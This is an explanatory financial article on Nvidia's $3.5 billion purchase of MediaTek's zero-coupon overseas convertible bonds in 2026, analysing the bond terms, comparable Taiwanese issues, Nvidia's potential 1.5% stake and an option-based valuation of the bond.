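# Terms and market reception of Nvidia's $3.5 billion investment in MediaTek

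## The two companies and how the deal came about

On 31 August 2026 Nvidia, the American company that leads the market for AI processors, said it had invested $3.5 billion in convertible bonds of MediaTek, Taiwan's largest chip designer. A convertible bond is a loan that the lender may exchange for shares in the borrower at a price fixed in advance. Nvidia will own about 1.5% of MediaTek if it exchanges all the bonds. In September 2031, MediaTek has to repay any bonds that Nvidia has not exchanged.

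In the joint announcement, NVIDIA (2026) described an investment "in convertible bonds issued by MediaTek", and Reuters also correctly referred to convertible bonds in its headline, *Nvidia invests $3.5 billion in MediaTek convertible bonds* (2026). Other coverage is less accurate. In *輝達35億美元認購聯發科ECB AI生態圈升級！達發、晶心科、九暘營收動能同步升溫* (2026), from the Taiwanese investment weekly 理財周刊, the opening paragraph describes Nvidia as subscribing to bonds, but a later heading uses the verb 入股, "to take a stake".

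MediaTek owes Nvidia the $3.5 billion it invested, even if MediaTek's share price falls. The deal is easy to mistake for a share purchase because Nvidia often buys shares in its partners. Earlier in 2026 it bought $2 billion of shares in Marvell, a competitor of MediaTek, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia invests $3.5B in MediaTek as part of expanded AI chip partnership* (2026). The value of that holding rises and falls with Marvell's share price.

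### How a convertible bond works

Harbour Chips, an invented company, has 1,000,000 shares that trade at $10 each. It raises $600,000 by selling a convertible bond to a single lender. Harbour must repay the bond after five years, on its maturity date. Until then, it pays 1% interest a year, called the coupon, which comes to $6,000.

The lender accepts 1% interest, less than it would want on an ordinary loan, because the bond lets it swap the $600,000 for 50,000 shares at $12 each. The $12 is called the conversion price. It is 20% above the share price on the day of the deal, so the conversion premium is 20%.

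The lender's decision at maturity depends on the share price at that time. The last column of the table shows the position of someone who instead bought $600,000 of Harbour's shares at $10. The table excludes coupons and dividends.

| Share price at maturity | What the lender does | What the lender ends up with | What a buyer of shares would have |
|---|---|---|---|
| $7 | Takes repayment | $600,000 | $420,000 |
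| $11 | Takes repayment | $600,000 | $660,000 |
| $18 | Converts into 50,000 shares | $900,000 | $1,080,000 |

At a share price of $7, the lender is far better off than the shareholder, provided Harbour can still pay its debts. At $11, the shares have risen but the lender has gained nothing, because exchanging a $12 claim for an $11 share would lose money. At $18, the lender gains from the rise, but less than the shareholder does. The premium is what the lender gives up in exchange for the promise of repayment.

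The lender's gain comes at the other shareholders' expense. On conversion, Harbour issues 50,000 new shares, bringing the total to 1,050,000, so an owner with 100,000 shares goes from 10% of the company to 9.5%. This reduction is called dilution. Harbour has also settled a $600,000 debt with shares worth $900,000. But if it had raised the money by selling new shares at $10, it would have issued 60,000 on the first day, whatever happened to the price afterwards.

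*The State of the Convertible Bond Market*, a memorandum from the law firm Cleary Gottlieb (Fleisher, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), gives the usual case for convertible bonds, which is that a company pays less interest than on a plain bond and dilutes shareholders less than it would by selling shares. It puts the typical maturity at five to seven years and the typical conversion premium at 25% to 30%. The bonds also tend to restrict when the holder may convert, often to the last few months before maturity or to the period after a large rise in the share price. Even without such a restriction, a lender rarely gains by converting early, because it then holds ordinary shares and has lost its claim to repayment.

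Convertible bonds were already a common way to finance AI infrastructure. Fleisher and colleagues estimate that the convertible bond market is worth roughly $300 billion and that AI-linked sectors such as data centres and power accounted for about a fifth of worldwide issuance in 2025. MediaTek's bond is an overseas convertible bond (ECB), which a Taiwanese company sells to investors abroad. It is denominated in US dollars, listed in Singapore, and pays no coupon. It has a 15% premium.

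### MediaTek, Google and Nvidia

MediaTek designs chips and outsources their manufacture, mainly to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that also makes most of Nvidia's processors. It became known for smartphone chips, but phones no longer bring in most of its revenue. In its earnings call of 31 July 2026, MediaTek (2026) said that mobile phones made up 41% of second-quarter revenue and that a group including connectivity, computing, car and television chips made up another 53%. Phone revenue had fallen 20% in a year, and the company expected global smartphone shipments to shrink by about 15% in 2026 as more expensive components raised the cost of handsets. Even so, its market value that day was $176 billion, the second highest on the Taiwan Stock Exchange, according to Reuters' *MediaTek plans $5 billion financing for AI data-center chips*.

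The attraction was custom AI chips, also called ASICs or XPUs, which are processors designed for one customer's AI work, usually as an alternative to Nvidia's general-purpose chips. The customers are mostly hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centres. They want better performance and a lower total cost of ownership, according to *MediaTek’s AI ASICs growth to offset smartphone weakness* (Ansari, 2026). In October 2025 MediaTek expected $1 billion of revenue from such chips in 2026, according to Reuters' *Taiwan's MediaTek targets billions in AI accelerator chip revenue by 2027* (2025). By July 2026 it expected more than $2 billion. It was due to start producing its first chip in the fourth quarter, with a second to follow in volume in 2028.

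MediaTek attributes the first chip to work with "a major US CSP customer" (cloud service provider), which it does not name. The industry believes the customer is Google. MediaTek helps design and supply Google's custom AI chip, the tensor processing unit (TPU). Google's parent, Alphabet, bought some of the same convertible bonds as Nvidia, and in 台灣大紀元's *認購聯發科可轉債 Google副總裁：投資優秀公司機會*, a Google senior vice president for AI and infrastructure calls the purchase a chance to invest in an excellent company. That is consistent with a close supply relationship but does not prove one. Google does not depend on a single supplier. Marvell disclosed in August that Google had also signed a TPU-related custom-chip deal with it, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA’s First Investment in a Taiwan-Listed Firm in Spotlight* (2026).

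Chen (2026), in *Nvidia, MediaTek deepen 20-year chip ties*, traces the overlap between Nvidia and MediaTek back more than 20 years, to competition in the market for PC chipsets, the supporting chips on a computer's main board. More recently, the two companies have built products together. MediaTek worked on the GB10, which joins an Nvidia graphics processor (GPU) to a central processor and powers the DGX Spark, a small computer for AI developers. RTX Spark applies the same idea to Windows PCs, which MediaTek expects in shops for the 2026 holiday season. MediaTek's Dimensity Auto chips for cars use Nvidia technology for cockpit graphics and AI functions.

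The two companies are at least partly rivals in the data centre, because a cloud company that runs its work on a custom MediaTek chip needs fewer Nvidia GPUs. A month before the bond deal, HotHardware found it somewhat ironic that MediaTek was preparing to ship a PC platform with Nvidia while raising money to compete with it. The August announcement partly joins the two lines of business, since MediaTek agreed to offer its customers NVLink Fusion, Nvidia's platform for connecting other companies' chips to its own AI systems.

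### From the July budget to the September issue

The financing became public in two steps, a month apart. On 31 July 2026, MediaTek's board approved what the company called a discretionary financing budget of $5 billion. On the earnings call, chief executive Rick Tsai said the budget was "to secure supply chain capacity" and to pay for an expansion from AI chips to complete systems and platforms. He described it as an option to use "when needed". In his prepared remarks, he did not mention a lender or say whether the money would come from loans, bonds or new shares.

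林 (2026) reports in *輝達砸千億認購海外可轉債！聯發科開盤股價一字鎖漲停* that MediaTek announced in a stock exchange filing on the evening of 31 August that it had priced its first overseas convertible bond, totalling $3.9 billion. It set the conversion price at NT$4,513.75, 15% above that day's closing price of NT$3,925. MediaTek and Nvidia released their joint announcement the same evening, after the market had closed, so the premium is over the price investors would pay before they knew about the deal.

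Liu (2026), in the technology news site DIGITIMES, estimates that Nvidia bought roughly 90% of the issue. Other buyers took the remaining $400 million. TrendForce, citing Reuters, reports that Alphabet was one of them, but Reuters gave no figure for Alphabet's share. MediaTek called the bond the largest of its kind in the history of Taiwan's capital market. The bond's size and timing suggest that MediaTek is counting it against the July budget, which would leave $1.1 billion of that budget unused.

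When a bond is priced, the parties settle the terms and the investors commit themselves, but the bonds are issued, and the money normally changes hands, some days later. 황 (2026), in *엔비디아-미디어텍 35억달러 동맹 ② '신의 한 수' 두 배 랠리 예고*, gives the issue date as 8 September 2026 and the maturity date as 8 September 2031. The Singapore listing was due the same day as the issue. So when Nvidia said on 31 August that it "has also invested" the money, the bonds were still eight days from being issued. Chen, writing on 15 September, treats the investment as made, which suggests the issue closed on schedule, although a completion notice from MediaTek or the Singapore Exchange would be better evidence.

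### Why a company with cash would borrow

MediaTek's *2026-Q1 Investor Conference* (2026) slides show cash of NT$184.5 billion (about $5.8 billion) at the end of March, more than the whole bond issue. The company could apparently have paid for a good deal of expansion by itself.

The same slides suggest why it might not want to. Cash fell by NT$50.8 billion in those three months. Financing activities, which can include dividends and debt repayments, used NT$31.1 billion and investments used NT$4.1 billion, while exchange rates added NT$2.1 billion. Day-to-day operations used the remaining NT$17.7 billion or so, even though the company earned a profit of roughly NT$24 billion that quarter. A profitable company can run down its cash like this when it builds up stock or pays suppliers before its customers pay. Other possible causes include the timing of bonuses or taxes, and one quarter is weak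 evidence of a trend.

Custom AI chips are likely to lengthen the time between MediaTek paying its suppliers and being paid by its customers. A designer that wants large numbers of advanced chips in 2027 has to reserve production at TSMC well ahead, along with capacity for advanced packaging, the step that joins processor and memory into one unit. MediaTek told investors that it also arranges memory and substrates (the base layers on which chips sit) for its data-centre customers, and memory was scarce in 2026. HotHardware interpreted the $5 billion as money for packaging capacity, TSMC wafers and hardware development, but MediaTek gave no figures for these items in its prepared remarks in July. The move from chips to whole systems is also likely to lengthen the wait, because a company that sells systems has to buy many more parts before it can send an invoice.

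MediaTek's target for 2027 is 15% to 20% of a market that it puts at $80 billion, which would mean sales of $12 billion to $16 billion. The entire company took in about $4.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or some $19 billion a year at that pace. If sales grow as planned, the expansion could tie up a large part of MediaTek's $5.8 billion reserve before the first payments arrive. The company would then have little left if an order was delayed or its phone business got worse.

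It was also a good time to sell a convertible bond. MediaTek's shares had risen 148.6% in 2026 by the end of July, Reuters reported, and the higher the share price, the fewer shares a company has to promise for each dollar it borrows. The bond has a zero coupon, so MediaTek pays no cash interest for five years. Its shareholders bear the cost instead, but only if the shares are trading above the conversion price when bondholders convert.

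None of this explains why Nvidia provided nine-tenths of the money. MediaTek, worth $176 billion, could probably have sold most of a $3.9 billion bond to investment funds, perhaps on slightly different terms. Tsai said in the joint announcement that Nvidia's investment "strengthens a collaboration" across cloud, PCs and cars, which suggests that MediaTek cared who the lender was as well as what the loan cost.

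## What the bond's terms say

Press reports agree that MediaTek borrowed $3.9 billion for five years, without collateral or a coupon, and that the lenders may convert the debt into shares at NT$4,513.75 each. *雙贏合作*, by 林, TrendForce and the brokerage KGI Securities (2026), leaves out several terms that affect what Nvidia will get back: the sum due at maturity, the exchange rate for conversion, any right to early repayment, the rules for adjusting the conversion price, any limit on resale and the names of the arranging banks.

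These terms may still be public. Taiwanese companies often publish such details when they price a bond, and the offering documents for a Singapore listing normally contain the full conditions. A standard form in Taiwan's disclosure rules covers a bond's trustee, underwriter, repayment method, early redemption and restrictive clauses. Valuing the bond precisely requires MediaTek's own documents as well as the news coverage.

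### Who bought the bonds

TrendForce, citing Taiwan's Commercial Times, reports that Nvidia subscribed to 17,500 bonds for $3.5 billion. Each bond therefore has a principal (the amount lent) of $200,000, a common size for Taiwanese bonds of this kind, which keeps small investors out. At $200,000 each, the whole issue comes to 19,500 bonds, so the other buyers took 2,000, worth $400 million.

Alphabet's purchase came from those 2,000 bonds. The amount is undisclosed, but it can't be more than $400 million. It is almost certainly less, and may be far less, because other investors also took part. Focus Taiwan's *Nvidia invests US$3.5B in MediaTek's record US$3.9B bond offering* (2026) and KGI both list international institutions among the buyers.

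Nvidia lent MediaTek at least 8.75 times as much as Alphabet did. Jay Liu (2026), in *MediaTek targets global AI leadership as Nvidia invests US$3.5 billion*, treats both companies' bond purchases as signs of confidence in MediaTek, and grouping them this way makes the difference in size easy to overlook.

Nvidia can probably sell its bonds without ever converting them. The Singapore listing makes resale easier, and a buyer would get both the right to repayment and the right to convert. A lock-up would bar Nvidia from selling for a set period, but the coverage doesn't mention one. It also doesn't mention a promise by MediaTek to hold off selling more shares or convertibles, which banks often ask for after an issue like this one.

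### A loan without collateral or a coupon

The bond is unsecured, meaning MediaTek has pledged no assets to back it. If MediaTek failed, Nvidia would generally rank behind lenders with collateral and ahead of shareholders. That risk looks small today because MediaTek's cash and short-term investments exceeded its borrowings by NT$224 billion (about $7 billion) at the end of 2025, according to KGI's figures. Issuing the bond raises cash and debt by the same amount, so it doesn't change that surplus at first, but the surplus shrinks as MediaTek spends the money.

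The news reports do not mention whether the bond has a negative pledge, which is a borrower's promise not to give collateral to later lenders unless existing lenders get the same protection. Unsecured lenders often ask for one, and it would matter here if MediaTek took out secured bank loans before 2031.

The zero coupon helps MediaTek's cash flow. An illustrative 4% coupon on $3.9 billion would cost the company $156 million a year. The five-year term lets MediaTek use the money until 8 September 2031, well past 2028, when it plans to produce its second custom AI chip in volume. It also gives Nvidia five years for MediaTek's shares to rise above the conversion price.

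The abbreviation ECB can be confusing. Financial News' *NVIDIA to Invest 4.7 Trillion Won in Taiwan's MediaTek* (2026) expands it as "euro convertible bonds". "Euro" is an old market term for bonds that a company sells outside its home market. It doesn't refer to the currency, and MediaTek borrowed US dollars.

### Why 0% does not mean free money

The 0% coupon means that MediaTek makes no interest payments during the life of the bond. Hon Hai, the world's largest contract server maker, said that the zero-coupon convertible it issued in October 2024 could cut its interest costs, according to the Taipei Times (2024). But a company can also pay its lenders at the end, by giving back more than it borrowed, so the coupon alone doesn't show whether MediaTek got the $3.9 billion for free.

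Gigabyte, a Taiwanese maker of computers and servers, agreed to do this in May 2026. It sold $500 million of five-year bonds at 100% of principal, with a 0% coupon. According to Washinmura's *GIGABYTE Completes Pricing for 5th Overseas Unsecured Convertible Bond* (2026), the company will repay the principal plus a yield of 2.25% a year, calculated every six months. Over ten half-years this compounds to

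(1 + 0.0225 / 2)^10 ≈ 1.1184

Gigabyte will owe about $559.2 million in May 2031 if nobody converts, including $59.2 million of interest that is not part of the coupon.

In October 2026 the Taiwanese contract chipmaker UMC priced two zero-coupon convertible bonds of $900 million each. According to 中央社's *聯華電子宣布18億美元海外可轉換公司債完成訂價* (2026), UMC will repay 97.99% of principal on the bond due in 2028 and 98.76% on the bond due in 2031. The yields are minus 1.35% and minus 0.25% a year. Investors accepted a small certain loss because they wanted the right to convert the bonds into shares.

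The next table shows three possible repayment sums for Nvidia's $3.5 billion, assuming exchange rates do not change. The last column shows the MediaTek share price at maturity above which Nvidia does better by converting.

| Repayment in 2031 | MediaTek owes Nvidia | Nvidia's yield if it never converts | Converting pays above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98.76% of principal, as on UMC's 2031 bond | $3.457 billion | −0.25% a year | NT$4,458 |
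| 100% of principal | $3.500 billion | 0% | NT$4,514 |
| 111.84% of principal, as on Gigabyte's bond | $3.914 billion | 2.25% a year | NT$5,048 |

All three bonds would have a 0% coupon, but the highest and lowest repayments differ by about $458 million. Readers therefore can't work out what the loan costs MediaTek from reports that give the coupon without the repayment sum. Even if MediaTek repaid exactly 100% of the principal, the loan would not be free, because MediaTek has given its lenders the right to convert the debt into shares.

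### The conversion price and the exchange rate

The conversion price is 115% of MediaTek's closing price on 31 August. A higher price would have been better for MediaTek's shareholders and worse for Nvidia.

The principal is in US dollars and the conversion price is in Taiwan dollars, so the bond needs an exchange rate to connect them. These bonds normally fix the rate at the start. Otherwise the number of shares that a lender receives would change with the currency market every day. The formula is

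shares per bond = $200,000 × fixed exchange rate ÷ NT$4,513.75

The reports do not give the fixed exchange rate, but we can estimate it from their other figures. TrendForce puts the maximum dilution at 1.67%, and KGI counts 1,605 million existing shares. For the new shares to make up 1.67% of the enlarged total, MediaTek would have to issue about 27.3 million. At NT$4,513.75 each, those shares correspond to NT$123 billion of debt. Dividing that by $3.9 billion gives a rate of roughly NT$31.5 to the dollar, at which each bond would convert into about 1,400 shares.

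This estimate depends on how Commercial Times calculated dilution. If it divided the new shares by the existing shares alone, the rate would be about NT$31.0. The higher figure is more plausible because KGI used a rate of about NT$31.7 to convert MediaTek's market value into dollars on 1 September.

A fixed exchange rate for conversion still leaves some currency risk. Suppose the fixed rate is NT$31.5 to the US dollar and the Taiwan dollar weakens to NT$35 by 2031. If MediaTek must repay $200,000 per bond regardless of the exchange rate, its share price must reach about NT$5,015 before converting is worth more than repayment, because each share is worth fewer US dollars.

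UMC's bonds, by contrast, are linked to the Taiwan dollar. UMC owes a fixed amount of Taiwan dollars but pays its value in US dollars at the time of payment. At the same exchange rates as before, a $200,000 bond with this link would be fixed at NT$6.3 million, and the lender would get back only $180,000. Nvidia would get back $3.15 billion on its whole $3.5 billion holding. Such a link would protect MediaTek at Nvidia's expense if the Taiwan dollar weakened, and Nvidia would gain at MediaTek's expense if it strengthened. News coverage describes MediaTek's bond as a dollar bond and mentions no link, but the offering documents are worth checking because a currency move of this size would matter more to Nvidia than the difference between UMC's repayment terms and full repayment.

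### When Nvidia can convert, and what could change

Holders can convert the bond at any time from three months after the issue date until maturity, according to 황. The issue date is 8 September, so Nvidia cannot get any MediaTek shares or votes from the bond before about 8 December 2026. Gigabyte's bondholders also have to wait three months, according to Washinmura's *Announcement of Pricing for the 5th Overseas Unsecured Convertible Bonds* (2026).

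The window is wider than on many convertible bonds. Nvidia can choose its moment over nearly five years, though converting early rarely pays.

Dividends are one reason to convert early. KGI forecasts a cash dividend of NT$67.5 a share for 2026, about 1.5% of the conversion price, and larger ones for the next two years. A bondholder does not receive dividends. To compensate, the terms of a convertible often lower the conversion price when the company pays them. For example, if MediaTek's shares traded at NT$3,925 and the terms compensated fully for a dividend of NT$67.5, the new conversion price would be

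NT$4,513.75 × (3,925 − 67.5) ÷ 3,925 ≈ NT$4,436

Each bond would then convert into about 1.7% more shares. If MediaTek instead split every share in two, the conversion price would have to halve, or the right to convert would lose much of its value. TrendForce calls NT$4,513.75 the "initial" conversion price, which suggests that the price can be adjusted, but does not list the events that trigger an adjustment. Some bonds compensate for every dividend and others only for dividends above a threshold.

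Early repayment could matter even more. Many convertibles let the company repay early once its share price has stayed well above the conversion price, often 30% above it, which for MediaTek would be about NT$5,868. With the shares at that price, a lender facing repayment would convert, since the shares would be worth more than the cash. The company can therefore use this right to make the lender convert before maturity, when the lender might have preferred to wait.

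Lenders may also have the right to demand repayment before maturity, for example after three years. If Nvidia had that right and used it in 2029, MediaTek would have to repay up to $3.5 billion two years early, possibly during a large expansion. Nvidia would be most likely to do this if MediaTek's shares had fallen, which is also when MediaTek would find it hardest to raise new money. The coverage does not report early-repayment rights for either side.

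### What the money is for

MediaTek's stated purposes are broad. *联发科董事会批准50亿美元可自由支配融资预算* (观点网, 2026) reports that the $5 billion July budget was for long-term growth and data-centre opportunities. Financial News reports that chief executive Rick Tsai named research and development and the supply chain as uses for the bond money. KGI, more specifically, expects most of the money to go towards securing supplies, especially substrates, and connects this with mass production of Google's TPU from 2027 to 2029.

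KGI also describes the $5 billion as capital spending, which usually means buildings and equipment, but its own forecasts make that use unlikely. It expects capital spending of NT$20.3 billion in 2026 and NT$35.7 billion in 2027, together about a third of $5 billion. Over the same two years, it expects inventories of parts and chips to grow from NT$67 billion to NT$208 billion. That increase of about NT$140 billion is more than the roughly NT$123 billion the bond raised. These are one brokerage's forecasts, but they suggest that inventories will need far more money than buildings and equipment.

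The bond has not covered all of MediaTek's needs. At the end of November, the company was in talks with several banks about a syndicated loan (one shared among lenders) of about NT$45 billion ($1.4 billion) for general working capital, according to 格隆汇's *联发科拟筹集14亿美元贷款 配合多家科技大厂自行开发AI芯片的需求* (2026). A bank loan costs interest but does not dilute shareholders. Together with the bond, the loan would bring MediaTek's new borrowing to about $5.3 billion, which is more than the July budget. MediaTek may therefore be counting the loan separately, or the final amount may be smaller.

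### Did Nvidia get ordinary terms?

Other Taiwanese companies have sold similar bonds for similar reasons. MiTAC, a server maker, raised $330 million in May 2026 to invest in its subsidiaries, according to Washinmura's *Announcement on the Pricing of the Company's First Overseas Unsecured Convertible Bonds* (2026). The chip distributor WT Microelectronics raised $350 million from convertibles and $389 million from depositary receipts, which represent shares and trade abroad, as Angel Liu reports in *WT Microelectronics breaks record in overseas fundraising*. The receipts covered 90 million shares, so WT's shareholders knew immediately how much of the company they were giving up in that part of the deal, while MediaTek's may not know until 2031.

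The table compares the bonds, and its last column shows the dilution if all holders convert. A dash marks a figure missing from the coverage. MediaTek, UMC, MiTAC, Gigabyte and Hon Hai all set a zero coupon.

| Issuer and date | Size | Conversion price | Premium | Repayment, % of principal | Use of proceeds | Dilution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MediaTek, August 2026 | $3.9 billion | NT$4,513.75 | 15% | — | Supply chain, research and development | 1.67% |
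| UMC, October 2026, due 2028 | $900 million | NT$179.19 | 17.5% | 97.99% | Machinery and plants | — |
| UMC, October 2026, due 2031 | $900 million | NT$202.06 | 32.5% | 98.76% | Machinery and plants | — |
| Gigabyte, May 2026 | $500 million | NT$371.81 | — | 111.84% | Materials priced in foreign currency | 5.97% |
| MiTAC, May 2026 | $330 million | NT$97.01 | — | — | Investment in subsidiaries | — |
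| Hon Hai, October 2024 | $700 million | NT$300 | 43.8% | — | Raw materials from overseas | 0.54% |
| WT Microelectronics | $350 million | — | — | — | Foreign-currency purchases | — |

MediaTek's bond is ordinary in form. Its zero coupon, $200,000 units, lack of collateral and three-month wait all have precedents among these companies. Its size and conversion premium stand out. A low premium favours the lender, and this one, at 15%, is the lowest in the table and well below the usual 25% to 30%.

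The closest comparison is the 2031 bond that UMC, another Taiwanese chip company, sold five weeks later with the same coupon and nearly the same maturity date. At UMC's premium of 32.5%, MediaTek's conversion price would have been about NT$5,201, and Nvidia would get 13% fewer shares on conversion. UMC's buyers also accepted repayment below 100% of face value, and they ordered about five times the amount on offer. Both companies' shares had more than doubled during the year, so share price gains don't explain why MediaTek accepted a lower premium.

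MediaTek's lower premium could have innocent explanations. Its bond is more than four times the size of UMC's 2031 bond, and a borrower usually has to offer better terms to place a record amount. Investors may also expect the two companies' shares to move by different amounts, which would affect the value of the right to convert. And the premium is only half of the price. If MediaTek's bond repays much less than 100%, the lower premium could balance the lower repayment. Comparing one term alone can mislead, as Gigabyte's bond shows, because its lenders receive a yield that UMC's do not.

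The other buyers' participation is some evidence that Nvidia did not get special treatment. The reports describe one issue with one conversion price, so Alphabet and the institutions appear to have bought the same bond as Nvidia. A normal sale to many investors would be stronger evidence, because these buyers took only about a tenth of the issue and may have bought partly because Nvidia was buying. A lender that takes 90% of a bond can also negotiate its terms in a way that a fund placing a small order cannot. The names of the arranging banks and an account of how they set the price would help to show whether Nvidia negotiated the terms. UMC named Morgan Stanley and Citigroup as its lead banks and HSBC as a further underwriter.

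Based on the terms reported so far, Nvidia got a standard Taiwanese convertible bond with a fairly generous conversion price. If MediaTek has to repay at least the bond's full face value in 2031, Nvidia's terms were clearly better than those UMC's investors accepted in October.

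## How much of MediaTek Nvidia could own, and what the bond is worth

Nvidia doesn't own any MediaTek shares yet, so any figure for its stake is an estimate of what it would own after converting. The estimate depends on the bond's fixed exchange rate. The reported dilution implies a rate of about NT$31.5 to the dollar, and 趙 (2026), in *輝達豪砸1100億「投資聯發科」 3大領域將深度合作*, puts Nvidia's $3.5 billion at NT$110.8 billion, which implies NT$31.66. At NT$31.6, between the two, Nvidia would receive

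$3.5 billion × 31.6 ÷ NT$4,513.75 ≈ 24.5 million shares

KGI counts 1,605 million existing shares. MediaTek's 2026 shareholder handbook provides a check: a dividend of NT$29 a share cost the company NT$46.51 billion, which works out at 1,604 million shares. Conversion normally creates new shares, so Nvidia's shares have to go into the total as well:

24.5 ÷ (1,605 + 24.5) ≈ 1.50%

If every bondholder converted, MediaTek would issue 27.3 million shares. Only 2.8 million of them would go to bondholders other than Nvidia, so Nvidia's stake would still round to 1.50%.

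The 1.67% that TrendForce reports is the dilution from all the bonds together, or 27.3 million new shares divided by the 1,632.3 million that would exist after full conversion. It is about a ninth larger than Nvidia's own stake would be. Existing shareholders would be diluted by the full 1.67%, so an investor with 1% of MediaTek would have 0.983% after full conversion. KGI's forecast of NT$264 in earnings per share for 2028 does not include any new shares, and full conversion would lower it to about NT$260.

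An error in the exchange rate makes little difference. Nvidia would own 1.48% at NT$31 to the dollar and 1.52% at NT$32. Dividends could matter more if the terms lower the conversion price to compensate for them. If the terms compensate in full for the three years of dividends that KGI forecasts, and the share price stays at NT$4,315, the conversion price would fall to about NT$4,254 and Nvidia's potential stake would rise to 1.6%.

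MediaTek may also be able to hand over existing shares that it has bought back. Issuers usually have that choice, according to the law firm Clifford Chance's *Guide to Equity-Linked Products in Asia Pacific* (2025). If MediaTek did this, the share count would stay the same and Nvidia would own 1.53%.

The holding would be small by any of these calculations. Foreign investors already own 921 million MediaTek shares, about 57% of the company, according to KGI. Nvidia's 24.5 million shares would equal less than four days of average trading volume.

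### Why dividing by market value goes wrong

A quicker method is to divide $3.5 billion by MediaTek's market value. KGI puts that value at $218.5 billion on 1 September, which gives a stake of 1.60%. The stake would be 1.76% at the previous day's closing price and 1.99% at the $176 billion market value that Reuters reported in July.

Dividing $3.5 billion by MediaTek's market value gives the share of the company that the money would buy on the stock market, so the result changes with the share price. At NT$3,925 a share, $3.5 billion would buy 28.2 million shares. Nvidia can convert its bond into only 24.5 million shares because the conversion price is higher, and that number does not change with the share price.

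The shortcut also leaves the new shares out of the total. Valuing MediaTek's existing shares at the conversion price, which gives about $229.3 billion, and adding Nvidia's $3.5 billion corrects both errors. The total is then $232.8 billion, and Nvidia's $3.5 billion is again 1.50% of it.

### What the shares would be worth

The table shows the value of Nvidia's 24.5 million shares at several prices, with the exchange rate held at NT$31.6. The last column assumes that MediaTek must repay 100% of the principal.

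| MediaTek share price | Where the price comes from | Value of Nvidia's shares | Better choice at maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| NT$1,145 | Low for the year to 1 September 2026 | $0.89 billion | Repayment |
| NT$3,925 | Close on 31 August, when MediaTek priced the bond | $3.04 billion | Repayment |
| NT$4,315 | Close on 1 September | $3.35 billion | Repayment |
| NT$4,513.75 | Conversion price | $3.50 billion | Either |
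| NT$4,640 | High for the year to 1 September 2026 | $3.60 billion | Conversion |
| NT$5,761 | Price at which Nvidia matches a 5% loan | $4.47 billion | Conversion |
| NT$6,600 | KGI's twelve-month target | $5.12 billion | Conversion |

On the day MediaTek priced the bond, the shares Nvidia could convert it into were worth $457 million less than its loan. That gap is the conversion premium in dollars. It isn't a loss, because Nvidia doesn't have to convert.

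MediaTek's shares had already traded above the conversion price before the deal, when they reached the year's high. Buyers of UMC's 2031 bond accepted a conversion price that is harder to reach. According to 中央社, it is above the highest price at which UMC's shares had ever traded.

At a MediaTek share price of NT$4,513.75, Nvidia would get the same value from taking shares as from repayment. The price would have to be higher for the investment to be worthwhile, because Nvidia could have earned interest on the money elsewhere. At 5% a year, $3.5 billion would grow to $4.47 billion in five years. For the MediaTek shares Nvidia would receive to be worth that much, their price would have to reach NT$5,761 by September 2031, a rise of about 8% a year from NT$3,925.

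An investor who spent $3.5 billion on MediaTek shares at NT$3,925 would have $5.89 billion, plus dividends, at a share price of NT$6,600, compared with Nvidia's $5.12 billion. If the shares fell back to NT$1,145, the investor would have $1.02 billion, while MediaTek would still owe Nvidia $3.5 billion.

### Splitting the bond into a loan and an option

Clifford Chance describes a convertible bond as ordinary debt with a built-in share option. Valuing the two parts separately shows what Nvidia paid for the option.

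Suppose MediaTek would have had to pay 5% a year on an ordinary five-year dollar loan. That rate is an assumption. A promise of $3.5 billion in 2031 is then worth

$3.5 billion ÷ 1.05^5 ≈ $2.74 billion

Nvidia lent $758 million more than that. In effect, it paid $758 million for the right to convert.

The Black–Scholes formula, the standard way to price an option, gives an estimate of what that right is worth. Its most uncertain input is volatility, which measures how widely the share price moves in a typical year. The formula is

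option value = S × e^(−qT) × N(d1) − K × e^(−rT) × N(d2)

S is the current value of the shares Nvidia would receive ($3.04 billion at NT$3,925), K is the repayment it would give up ($3.5 billion) and T is five years. The dividend yield, q, is 1.6%, in line with KGI's forecast for 2026, and r is the 5% interest rate in continuously compounded form, 4.88%. N is the cumulative normal distribution. With volatility of 40%, N(d1) is 0.682 and N(d2) is 0.337, so

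option value ≈ $1.92 billion − $0.92 billion ≈ $0.99 billion

Together the loan and the option are worth about $3.73 billion, or $235 million more than Nvidia paid. Under the model's pricing assumptions, the probability that converting will be worth more than repayment at maturity, N(d2), is about 34%, so repayment is more likely.

The next table shows how far the total depends on the two main assumptions.

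| Interest rate | Volatility 30% | Volatility 40% | Volatility 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | $3.59 billion | $3.83 billion | $4.05 billion |
| 5% | $3.51 billion | $3.73 billion | $3.95 billion |
| 6% | $3.43 billion | $3.65 billion | $3.86 billion |

Higher volatility makes the bond more valuable because Nvidia gains from large rises in MediaTek's share price, while its right to repayment limits its losses from large falls. Assuming 5% interest and 30% volatility, the bond was worth almost exactly what Nvidia paid. MediaTek's shares have been much more volatile than that, trading between NT$1,145 and NT$4,640 within a year. But the option lasts five years, and a year of unusually large moves may not be a good guide to the next five.

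The estimate also depends on some unreported terms. With 5% interest and 40% volatility, repayment on Gigabyte's terms (111.84% of principal) would raise the bond's value to $3.96 billion, while repayment on UMC's terms (98.76%) would lower it only to $3.71 billion. MiTAC promised face value plus a 2.5% yield, according to Washinmura. If that is an annual rate, MiTAC will repay about 113% of principal. Full compensation for dividends would make MediaTek's bond worth about $3.90 billion.

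The bond would be worth less if MediaTek can force Nvidia to convert by moving to repay it early. Clifford Chance says issuers can usually do this once the share price reaches 120% to 130% of the conversion price. MediaTek might therefore be able to do so at a share price as low as NT$5,417, when the shares Nvidia received would be worth $4.2 billion. Nvidia would keep the gain up to that point but lose the bond's protection if the shares later fell.

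The bond's value also changes with the share price. At the 1 September close of NT$4,315, the bond is worth $3.93 billion under the same assumptions, about $200 million more than a day earlier. Nvidia might not get that much in a sale, since few investors would buy a $3.5 billion block without a discount.

### Currency exposure

If MediaTek owes a fixed number of US dollars, Nvidia has no currency risk on repayment, but it does on the shares, which trade in Taiwan dollars. At KGI's target price of NT$6,600, Nvidia's MediaTek shares would be worth $5.12 billion at NT$31.6 to the dollar, $4.62 billion at NT$35 and $5.78 billion at NT$28.

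The exchange rate also affects the break-even price. At NT$28 to the dollar, 24.5 million shares would be worth more than $3.5 billion at any share price above about NT$4,000, so Nvidia could gain by converting even if the shares were well below the conversion price.

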